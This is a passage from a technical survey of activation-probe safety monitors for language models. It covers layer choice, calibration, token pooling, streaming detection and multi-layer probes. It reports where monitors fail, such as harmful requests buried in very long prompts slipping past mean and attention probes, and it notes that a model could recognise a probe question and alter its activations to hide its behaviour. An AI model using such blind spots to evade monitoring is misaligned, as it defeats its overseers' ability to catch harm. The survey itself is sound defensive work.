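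The depth at which a concept becomes readable can depend more on the exact label than on the concept's name. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probed models before they answered questions from Eedi, a collection of mathematics questions for students. Probes for which of 23 misconceptions was behind a question improved steeply in the first few layers, while probes for whether an answer was correct stayed close to chance there and improved only in the middle-to-late layers. The misconception probes did almost as well without the answer option, so they may have relied partly on the question's topic, which early layers can supply. Judging an answer requires some of the mathematics.

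### Separable is not the same as calibrated

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in another study of mistakes, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the written reasoning of four models. The models often carried the error through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. Phan and colleagues trained probes to distinguish these runs from runs in which both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On GSM8K, the source of the training questions, the probes' AUROC was close to 1 almost from the first layers.

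These probes had an easier task than those on Eedi because they read activations averaged over the final answer, which the model wrote with the error already in its context. An answer that corrects a faulty calculation without saying so may also be worded differently from one that repeats a correct calculation, and low layers can pick up wording. To check that the probes were not just responding to the style of corrupted reasoning, Phan and colleagues compared runs that recovered from the error with runs that did not. The two groups had distinct activations, but their answers also differed, so wording could still explain the result.

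The low layers separated the runs well but were poorly calibrated. A probe is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the examples with a score near 0.8 are positive. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

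where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions.

Suppose two positive examples score 0.97 and 0.95, and two negative ones score 0.85 and 0.80. Every positive example scores above every negative one, so the AUROC is 1. Yet a threshold of 0.5 labels all four positive, and the average score is 0.89 although only half of the examples are positive. A sweep that reports only AUROC would not reveal either problem at this layer.

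In Phan and colleagues' sweep, calibration improved significantly in the middle layers. At each model's best layer, the calibration error was at most 0.019 on GSM8K and 0.026 on MATH500, a set of harder problems from outside the training source. On MATH500, the error fluctuated from layer to layer, while the AUROC stayed high at most depths. A probe's threshold can therefore become unreliable on new data even when the probe still ranks examples well.

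Poor calibration is easy to correct on familiar data. If $z$ is the probe's output before the sigmoid, the operator can fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on held-out examples and use $\sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$ as the new score. If $\alpha > 0$, the examples stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Without such a correction, comparing layers at one fixed threshold confuses how well each layer separates the classes with where its scores lie.

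### The dispute over the best layer

This confusion affects a result that seems to be among the clearest in favour of deeper layers. In *SafeSpec*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attach a small neural network, the safety head, to a model that checks text drafted by a faster one. If the head scores a passage below 0.4 for safety, the system goes back, inserts a reminder to consider harm, and samples new continuations. They trained separate heads at five depths of Qwen3-32B and tested the whole system against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Without a defence, 65% of the attacks succeeded.

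| Layer of the safety head (of 64) | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 6% |
| 8 | 15% | 6% |
| 16 | 5% | 11% |
| 32 | 4% | 14% |
| 64 | 7% | 10% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that safety-related features are not yet linearly separable at layers 4 and 8, but the shallow heads may only give higher safety scores overall, in which case a stricter threshold would close much of the gap. Across all five rows, the heads that caused the system to refuse more harmless prompts (last column) let fewer attacks through. A single head run at several thresholds would produce the same pattern. An AUROC for each head, or a comparison at equal refusal rates, would show whether the shallow heads separate the classes worse.

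The rest of the system also hides much of what the head does. When Xu and colleagues made the system refuse whenever the last-layer head raised an alarm, it refused 73% of the harmless prompts. Resampling reduced this to 10%. The table's results therefore reflect the whole defence and are only indirect evidence about readability.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that seems to point the other way. Their detector is trained only on safe text and flags inputs that look unusual by comparison. A network called a sparse autoencoder first converts each activation into a long list of features, most of them zero. The detector groups the safe examples into clusters and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. On jailbreak attacks against Gemma-4-26B, it had an AUROC of 0.940 at layer 8 and 0.963 at layer 12, but only 0.828 at layer 25, the default.

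The same sweep gives reasons to doubt that this reflects what Gemma's layers contain. Layer 29 is deeper still, yet the detector scored 0.930 there. In Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.799 at layer 24, 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.785 at layer 28. It would be strange for a concept to become so much more readable after one block and then lose that gain within three more.

The detector's settings are a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues kept the numbers of clusters and features selected for the main experiments, which used the default layer, and ran each layer only once. Elsewhere in the paper, using 25 clusters instead of 50 lowered the average AUROC for another model, Ministral 8B, from 0.914 to 0.767 at the same layer, a change about as large as the jump in Llama. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.983 at Gemma's layer 25, where the detector did poorly, though the probe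 was tested on a broader set that included toxic language and harmful requests. Gemma's shallow layers suited this detector, but a trained probe's performance might vary much less with depth.

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with two linear boundaries to recognise 14 categories of harm. They compared Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The figures below are averages over the categories.

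| Layer (of 32) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned: accuracy (%) | 91.0 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 96.4 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
| Tuned: false positives (%) | 15.7 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Tuned: misses (%) | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Base: accuracy (%) | 95.6 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 94.2 |

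In the base model, accuracy shows no trend with depth. In the tuned model, accuracy is highest in the last three layers, but it rises and falls before then, and layer 24 is no more accurate than layer 4. A smaller tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B, improved more steadily, from 81.2% at layer 4 to 89.0% at layer 28. Uehara and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves safety information towards the later layers. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on two tuned models and one base model, and they tested only on data from the same source as the training data.

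The reported difference between layers of about 3 percentage points is right for the base model, but in the two tuned models the best layer beats the worst by 7.5 and 7.8 points. Even these gaps may understate how much the choice of layer matters for a monitor. In the tuned 9B model, the classifiers at layers 4 and 30 missed almost the same share of harmful inputs, but the layer 4 classifier wrongly flagged 15.7% of harmless inputs, compared with 0.5% for the layer 30 classifier.

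The strongest evidence against a general rule is that the best layer can differ widely between concepts in the same model. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest result from an agent's tool contained planted instructions. The best layer for this in Qwen3.5-9B was 2, compared with 30 for harm categories in the previous result. The best layer for planted instructions was 7 of 24 in the 2B version, 18 of 64 in the 27B version, and 38 of 78 in the much larger GLM-5.2. It came later in the other four models.

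These peaks are at 6%, 29%, 28% and 49% of the depth, so neither a fixed layer nor a fixed fraction would have found them all, even within one family of models. The depth of the peak depends on both the concept and the model. Dong and colleagues also trained probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945, so instruction tuning can't fully explain readability.

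A peak as early as layer 2 is somewhat suspect. Dong and colleagues tested on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all absent from training, so memorised attack phrases can't explain it. But their negative examples were turns whose latest tool result contained no attack. Kale and Vishwanath showed that position and text length alone can distinguish such turns from attacked ones, and cues of that kind can carry over to new tasks. A probe on very early layers also has little besides surface features to use. Scoring matched clean versions of the attacked turns at every layer would show whether the early peak remains.

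### How much of a peak is luck

Calling one layer "the best" assumes that its lead is real. Suppose every layer of a 32-layer network supports a probe with a true accuracy of 90%, and the test has 200 examples. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 results would average about two standard errors above the true value, or 94%, and the sweep would show a peak where none exists. In practice, all the layers are tested on the same examples and tend to fail on the same ones, so the inflation is smaller, but the highest result is still biased upward.

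Published sweeps often have this much noise. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, each misconception had about three test examples per round of cross-validation, and the results varied between rounds by up to 0.09. The paper warns against interpreting differences of a few hundredths. In Diera and Scherp's sweeps, the best layer beat the average layer by 2 to 9 points, with 95% intervals of ±1 to ±3 points.

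A test can also be too easy to show how readability changes with depth, because every layer passes it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports linear probes for 164 concepts at successive stages of a model's training. At every stage after the start, the median accuracy was at least 99.8%, and about nine in ten concepts reached 99%. The paper points out that scores this high can't be used to rank 24 layers. Measuring AUROC instead didn't help. Comparing layers requires harder examples, such as harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

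### Choosing a layer

An operator comparing layers should first choose the measure by which the monitor will be judged, usually the share of harmful inputs caught at a fixed, low false positive rate. The probe's form and the token it reads should match the eventual system, since a different probe may work best at a different layer. Settings such as regularisation strength should be tuned separately at each depth. Otherwise the comparison favours the layer on which they were tuned, as may have happened with Chen and colleagues' detector.

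The examples then have to be split by source, not at random, because testing a probe on prompts from a template it was trained on is a poor test. One group is used to train the probes, a second to choose the layer, a third to set the threshold, and a fourth is held back for the final test. Dong and colleagues chose which layers to report by their scores on the strictest test set, as they acknowledge, and they advise operators to use a small separate set instead. Reusing a test set for selection doesn't always distort the comparison between layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* includes a related check on choosing the best direction within each layer. When the directions were chosen on one held-out set and scored on another, the best layer changed for only one combination of model and concept, and the layer the paper used stayed within 0.006 AUROC of the best.

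A plot of probe accuracy by layer should include two baselines. One is a probe on the averaged token vectors at layer 0, which measures how well vocabulary alone predicts the concept. The other is a probe on a different, much smaller model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used Llama-3.2-1B for this second baseline, and the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72 from the prompts, even though that model had never produced the derailed responses. The 70B model's probe reached 0.74 at layer 20, which is only slightly higher, and did not clearly exceed the baseline until its accuracy plateaued in later layers.

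Counting the examples on which two candidate layers disagree helps to compare them. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test examples, layer 24 gets 30 right that layer 16 gets wrong, and the reverse is true for 20. Layer 24 leads by 1 percentage point, but the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{30 + 20}/1000$, or 0.7 percentage points, so this test does not distinguish the two layers.

Which layer to use depends on how much computation an earlier one saves. For a truncated model, the natural choice is the earliest layer that performs indistinguishably from the best. An operator who reuses activations saves almost nothing by choosing an earlier layer, so a layer in the middle of a plateau, where its neighbours do equally well, is safer than an isolated peak. Convenience can also decide the choice. Uehara and colleagues used layer 32 in their main experiments even though layer 30 had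 scored higher, partly because they had already run some of those experiments at layer 32.

The plateau also has to hold on unfamiliar data, where the choice of layer can matter more, so the data used to choose the layer should include at least one source that the probes never trained on. Dong and colleagues built a Chinese copy of their English test environment and trained Qwen3-8B probes in each language. Probes trained on Chinese transferred to English fairly evenly across layers, but transfer from English to Chinese depended more on the layer, which a sweep on English data alone would not have shown.

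Once the layer and threshold are fixed, the untouched group shows how many false alarms and misses to expect on a new source. The operator can use it this way only once. If they switch to another layer because the result is disappointing, they have used the group to select a layer and need a fresh source for the next check.

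## Turning many readings into one verdict

A 1,000-token prompt produces 40,000 activations in a 40-layer network. A linear probe could score each of them, but a monitor needs a single score to compare with its threshold. Most monitors combine the token scores from one layer, and some also combine scores across layers. The rule for combining token scores makes a modest difference on short texts, but on very long ones a poor choice can make the monitor miss everything.

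### Combining tokens

Let $z_j = w \cdot h_j + b$ be a linear probe's score for token $j$, before the sigmoid, in a text of $n$ tokens. Two simple rules are to keep only the last token's score and to take the mean:

$$S_{\text{last}} = z_n, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j.$$

The last-token rule works only if the network's attention has carried the evidence to that position. The mean uses every token but weights them all equally.

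For a linear probe, averaging the scores is the same as averaging the activations and scoring the result, but the order matters when taking a maximum. Taking the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens may produce a vector unlike the activation of any single token. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that this kind of maximum worsened probes on GPT-4o's activations. They also found that averaging activations of equalised length did much worse than using the last token. The rules below therefore take the maximum over scores.

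An exponential moving average gives the most weight to recent tokens, and the monitor keeps its highest value:

$$E_j = \alpha z_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}, \quad E_0 = 0, \qquad S_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j E_j.$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed this rule in their work for Anthropic on classifiers that need little compute. They set $\alpha = 0.5$, so the newest token gets half the weight in the average, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

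An attention probe learns which tokens to count. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small network first converts each activation $h_j$ into a vector $y_j$. The score is then

$$S_{\text{att}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(q \cdot y_k)}.$$

Training sets both $q$, which determines how much a token counts, and $v$, which determines what it contributes. Each pair of $q$ and $v$ is called a head, and a probe with several heads adds up their results. Each new token changes the weights, but the monitor can update a head's result without rereading the text. It keeps running totals of $\exp(q \cdot y_j)(v \cdot y_j)$ and $\exp(q \cdot y_j)$, and divides the first by the second.

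Kramár and colleagues also tried replacing each head's weighted average with its largest single contribution, a rule they call MultiMax:

$$S_{\text{max}} = \sum_{h} \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j).$$

The last rule averages within every run of $m$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$S_{\text{window}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} a_j}.$$

McKenzie and colleagues introduced it with plain averages. Kramár and colleagues added the attention weights, and by default they use windows of 10 tokens.

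Suppose harmless tokens score −2, tokens in a harmful passage score 4, and the monitor raises an alarm when a text's combined score is above 0. A 50-token harmful passage makes up half of a 100-token text but only 0.5% of a 10,000-token one. A third text consists of 10,000 harmless tokens, one of which happens to score 4. For the attention rule, suppose a token scoring 4 gets 20 times the weight of any other.

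| Rule | 100 tokens, 50 harmful | 10,000 tokens, 50 harmful | 10,000 harmless tokens, one scoring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −1.97 | −2.00 |
| Attention | 3.71 | −1.45 | −1.99 |
| Highest single token | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Highest moving average | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Highest 10-token window (plain average) | 4.00 | 4.00 | −1.40 |

The mean of the long harmful text is $(50 \times 4 - 9{,}950 \times 2)/10{,}000 = -1.97$, almost the same as for a harmless text. A 10-token window inside the harmful passage still averages 4. The stray token raises a false alarm under the moving average because it counts for half, so the average is $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. In a window it is one token of ten, and the average stays well below 0. Only the windowed maximum classifies all three texts correctly.

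### The comparison on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard for a monitor to detect because they look much like ordinary security work. The attack prompts include a request for instructions on executing an SQL injection, a common way to break into a database, while the harmless ones include a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. Security experts curated and labelled both sets. The probes read only the user's input, at the layer halfway through the model.

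The training data had about 3,200 examples, none of them long. For the long test prompts, Kramár and colleagues combined a request with code from software repositories. They put harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

They set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error,

$$\frac{\sum_i \omega_i e_i}{\sum_i \omega_i},$$

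where $e_i$ is the miss rate or false positive rate on dataset $i$. The weight $\omega_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on an ordinary dataset therefore cancels out a fall of ten points in the miss rate on an attack dataset. The thresholds, like the probes, came from short texts only.

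| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long texts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

On short attacks, the six probes' miss rates are within 7 percentage points of each other. On long ones, the mean and attention probes miss most attacks, while the rolling-window probe misses few. Their miss rates are consistent with a test of 231 prompts in which the mean probe missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the rolling-window probe 7. The gap is far too large to be chance, although 7 misses are too few to estimate the rolling-window probe's true miss rate very precisely.

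The exact figures also depend on the weights. In an earlier version, misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5, which led to stricter thresholds. The rolling-window probe then missed 10% of the long attacks and flagged 0.4% of the long harmless prompts. The mean probe missed all of the long attacks and 30% of the short ones.

The attention probe's failure can be explained from its formula. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, each with $e^{\Delta}$ times the weight of a harmless token, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their attention scores. For the request to receive half of the total weight, $\Delta$ must be about $\ln 49 \approx 3.9$ in a 1,000-token prompt and about $\ln 45{,}000 \approx 10.7$ in a 900,000-token prompt. Training on short texts does little to produce such a large gap. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised too few alarms on long texts and flagged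 none of the long harmless prompts, although they say at one point that attention weighting leads to too many alarms on long texts.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer text offers more chances for a stray high score. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, but a 900,000-token prompt would do so 59% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but this pattern fits the finding that a MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over a window before taking the maximum helps because noise would have to persist for several tokens to raise a false alarm. Setting the threshold on long harmless texts would also reduce false alarms, but the probe would then miss more harmful texts.

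The ordinary attention probe did about as well as the rolling-window probe when its training data included long texts. But training cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. Changing the pooling rule therefore gives about the same performance as adding long training texts, at a lower cost.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. Starting from an attention probe, it came up with taking the maximum across tokens on its own, and its final design also used the minimum. That probe missed 4.8% of the long attacks and flagged 1.7% of the long harmless prompts. Its overall error was indistinguishable from the rolling-window probe's when the researchers resampled their training runs.

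No rule was best on every kind of input. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of conversations that become malicious only over several turns. The highest moving average missed only 5% of them, but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. On 12 public classification datasets, with Gemma 2 9B as the backbone, the plain attention probe matched or slightly beat the designs made for long texts. An operator whose traffic resembles the training data has little to gain from the more elaborate rules.

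### Verdicts during generation

A monitor that checks the model's answer has to update its verdict as each token arrives, before the answer is complete. The difficulty is mostly in training, because labels usually cover a whole exchange. A harmful example may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and the label doesn't indicate where the harm starts.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic trains probes for this setting. They first smooth the scores over a sliding window of $M = 16$ tokens,

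$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k},$$

so that one stray token can't condemn an answer. They then weight each position's cross-entropy by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} \omega_t\,\text{CE}\bigl(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\bigr), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

Here $y$ is the label of the whole exchange, $T$ is its length in tokens, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores. A very large $\tau$ would weight every position equally. They used $\tau = 1$.

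Equal weights cause trouble when two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph but only one, labeled 1, goes on to give instructions for making a weapon. The other stays harmless and is labeled 0. The activations the probe reads in the shared paragraph are identical, so it has to give the same score $s$ in both. With equal weights, the paragraph's contribution to the loss is proportional to $-\log s - \log(1-s)$, which is smallest at $s = 0.5$. The probe would learn to score the harmless opening near 0.5, and a monitor that acts on any high score along the way would raise many false alarms.

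The softmax weights largely remove this pressure. Suppose the opening makes up half of the harmful exchange and scores −3, while the instructions make up the other half and score 3. With equal weights, the opening would add about 1.5 to the loss. With softmax weights, it gets $1/(1+e^6)$, or 0.25%, of the total weight and adds less than 0.01, so the probe can give it a low score.

In a harmless exchange, the same weights make training stricter. If the probe wrongly gives a passage a high score, that passage gets most of the weight and a large penalty. This suits a monitor that stops the answer at its first alarm, because one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless reply. Weighting by the score's absolute value would not work, because it would penalize strongly negative scores at the start of a harmful exchange.

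Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, made by human testers who hadn't contributed to the training data. Probes with neither smoothing nor softmax weights let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Smoothing worked best over windows of around 16 tokens. Training on the highest score so far, which mimics a monitor that stops at the first alarm, did worse, perhaps because only one token in each exchange then affects the probe's weights. The test texts were at most 20,000 tokens long, so these results don't show how the method would handle prompts as long as the longest ones in the Gemini study.

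After training, an exponential moving average replaces the sliding window because it stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the moving average, so the probe runs with a slightly different smoothing rule from the one it was trained with.

The softmax weights have a weakness of their own. At the start of training, the probe's scores are mostly noise, and the loss concentrates on whichever tokens happen to score high. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, phases the weighting in instead. If $p_t$ is the probe's estimate of the probability of harm at token $t$, the weights are

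$$\omega_t \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\, p_t}{\tau}\right), \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{sd}(p)}{c},\, 1\right),$$

where $\text{sd}(p)$ is the standard deviation of the estimates and $c$ is a constant. While the estimates are all alike, $\beta$ is near zero and every token counts equally.

The report compares three losses on the same data, backbone and probe design. The F1 score in the table below combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The token-level AUROC measures whether tokens after the onset of harm score higher than earlier tokens and tokens in safe responses.

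| Training loss | F1 on whole responses | Token-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.854 | 0.923 |
| Softmax weights, after Anthropic | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Softmax weights phased in | 0.873 | 0.948 |

Nearly all the improvement in locating harm comes from the softmax weights themselves. Phasing them in improved verdicts on whole responses but barely changed where in the text the probe reacted.

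Part of this evaluation used SingStreamBench, a test that Ant Group built because most harmful responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. On such data, a detector can seem fast just by reacting to the question. The new test includes safe refusals of harmful questions, safe openings with safe continuations, and long disclaimers before the harmful part. Its core set has 210 manually checked examples.

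The same concern applies to Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), which reports that 86.3% of the harmful responses it detected triggered an alarm within the first 10% of their tokens. The test responses came from existing benchmarks and may have been harmful from the start, which would make the early alarms less impressive. The figure also excludes harmful responses that PGuard missed.

PGuard instead addresses the labelling problem by training on texts with labels for individual segments and applying the loss only to selected positions near the end of each segment. The paper also compares probes that score each token separately with ones that carry a memory from token to token, either as several moving averages of different lengths or as a small recurrent network. On general safety benchmarks, the versions with memory beat the memoryless one by 0.3 to 6.5 points of average F1. But on questions about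 cyberattacks and dangerous science, the memoryless version did best with Qwen3.5-9B, scoring 0.833 against 0.789 and 0.773. Each of these inputs is a single question, so the last token may already hold most of what a probe needs.

Even a low score on a safe opening can help predict whether the response will become harmful. Ant Group's researchers took 500 responses that were safe so far, recorded SingProbe's score, and let the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations became harmful in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43% in the highest. Part of this difference probably reflects the question rather than the opening, since 350 of the 500 came from harmful responses and the activations the probe reads include information about what the user asked. The warning is useful for a monitor either way, but an alarm at that point would still stop many answers that would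 have stayed safe.

### Asking a question first

An operator can prompt the model to gather the evidence at one token, so the probe doesn't have to search all of them. In this method, which Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing, the monitor adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and asks for "Yes" or "No". It then runs the model on the question and probes the last token, because the model has to bring the relevant information there to predict the answer.

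The tests used GPT-4o and covered harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labelled examples, and their lead over ordinary last-token probes was largest when labels were scarce. They also often worked well when trained on English and tested on other languages, though the evidence was mixed. With enough training examples, ordinary probes could also beat the model's own yes-or-no answer, so asking the question helps less as the dataset grows.

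The question means that the probe no longer comes almost free. Tillman and Mossing copied the conversation into a new prompt, which requires a second forward pass over the whole text. If the question also appears before the text, the model needs a separate pass for every category of harm, because each opening changes all the later activations. If it appears only at the end, a single pass over the text can serve every category. Let $C_{\text{text}}$ and $C_{\text{q}}$ be the costs of processing the text and one question, and let $N$ be the number of categories. The extra cost is roughly

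$$N\,(C_{\text{text}} + C_{\text{q}}) \quad \text{or} \quad C_{\text{text}} + N\,C_{\text{q}}.$$

For a 2,000-token conversation, ten categories and 50-token questions, the first case requires 20,500 extra tokens and the second requires 2,500. Putting the question only at the end was almost as accurate, so Tillman and Mossing used that version in their main experiments. An operator could in principle reduce the extra tokens to the 500 in the questions by adding each question directly to the original conversation and reusing the model's stored results, but Tillman and Mossing did not test this.

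Tillman and Mossing also point out that a model disposed to hide its behaviour could treat the question as a sign that someone is checking, and change its activations in response. A probe that only reads activations from the original run gives the model no such sign.

### Combining layers

Each layer produces an activation for each token, and the simplest way to use several layers is to join their activations into one long vector. Cunningham and colleagues did this for every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and trained a single linear probe on the result. When the threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes on fewer layers consistently missed more.

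SIREN, which Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, present as a replacement for guard models, selects from the layers before joining them. It averages each layer's activations over the tokens and trains a linear probe on each average, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. From each layer it keeps the coordinates with the largest weights. It then multiplies them by a weight for the layer,

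$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}},$$

where $f_\ell$ is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0. A small neural network classifies the combined list. In Llama 3.2 1B, one setting kept only 571 of 32,706 coordinates and still reached an average F1 of 84.0%, compared with 85.8% at the best setting.

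Jiao and colleagues report that SIREN beat the best single-layer probes by about 8 points of F1 on Qwen3-4B. That gap overstates what the extra layers contribute, because the single-layer probes were linear and SIREN's final classifier was a nonlinear neural network. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of network on the coordinates from one layer. Weighting the layers by their validation scores rather than equally added 1.3 points on both backbones tested.

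SIREN can monitor an answer as the model writes it by averaging over the tokens so far. The researchers found that this worked on written reasoning without extra training. But, as in the worked example above, a harmful passage moves the running average less when it follows a longer harmless opening.

SIREN also scored lower in Alibaba's tests. *PGuard* reports that a version of SIREN on Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 0.741 on prompts and 0.737 on responses, below every version of PGuard. Jiao and colleagues report 0.863 for SIREN on the same backbone. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two averages cover different benchmarks and Jiao and colleagues average F1 over the harmful and harmless classes. Several of the benchmarks in the PGuard tests were also absent from SIREN's training data.

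PGuard can weight the layers differently for each token. It computes a score $w_g \cdot h_\ell$ for every layer it reads, converts the token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the activations. Unlike joining, averaging keeps the vector the same length however many layers the probe reads.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, combine the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers, using the same method for both steps. They compared three methods on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to chatbots, with Llama 3.2 3B as the backbone. Taking a mean or maximum gave an F1 of 73.5%, learning one importance score per token and per layer gave 80.5%, and a full attention mechanism gave 84.5%. The ranking was the same on two other backbones. The probes also grew from about 3,000 trainable parameters to 100,000 and then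 35 million, so some of the gain may come from size. The results show the value of learned weights, but not whether reading more layers helps, because all three versions read every layer.

*SingProbe Technical Report* tests the number of layers more directly, keeping the probe's design and training fixed.

| Layers read | AUROC for harmful responses | AUROC for false statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the last) | 0.965 | 0.775 |
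| 3 | 0.968 | 0.796 |
| 8 | Between 0.965 and 0.968 | 0.799 |

Reading three layers instead of one improved detection of harmful responses a little and false statements more, but going from three to eight added almost nothing. SingProbe therefore reads three layers by default, one each from the shallow, middle and deep parts of the network. One reason to expect diminishing returns is that the residual stream carries earlier layers' output forward.

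Differences between the two studies may explain why this seems to conflict with Anthropic's result that more layers kept helping. Cunningham and colleagues counted attacks that got through at a strict threshold, where large differences can barely change AUROC. Their test also consisted of deliberate attempts to evade detection. Their probe was linear, while SingProbe's has an attention mechanism that may extract more from each layer. Neither study shows how many layers an operator needs in general.

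Reading every layer adds little computation for an operator who reuses activations, because the model runs all the layers anyway. But it rules out stopping early, since the probe needs activations from the last layer. Even a probe that reads only layers 8, 20 and 32 of a 40-layer network requires 80% of the forward pass. Combining readings across tokens still allows early stopping, because every prompt token's activation at layer 16 is available once that layer has processed the whole prompt.

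A probe can still combine several layers in a shortened network, as long as they all lie below the cut. A probe on layers 4, 10 and 16 needs no more of the forward pass than a probe on layer 16 alone. It is unclear how much the two additional layers would help, because the tests by Anthropic and Ant Group varied the number of layers without keeping the deepest layer the same.

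## Removing the layers above the probe

A probe at layer 22 of a 36-layer network does not use the 14 layers above it, so a truncated model omits them. Removing them does not reduce accuracy, because later layers have no effect on earlier ones and the probe reads the same activations. Accuracy can fall only if the operator probes a lower layer than they would otherwise have chosen.

A model that has to do more than feed a probe usually needs more training after its upper layers are removed. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) shortened four language models for text embedding, which turns a text into one vector for uses such as search, and trained each shortened model for 1,000 steps. With 30% of its layers removed, Mistral 7B lost only 0.1 points from a benchmark score of about 63, while Qwen2 7B got noticeably worse. The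 lower half of Llama 3 8B beat a complete Phi-3 model of about the same size as that half. An operator with a fixed budget may therefore do better with part of a strong model than with all of a weaker one, although embedding is a different task from detecting harm.

### Building a truncated classifier

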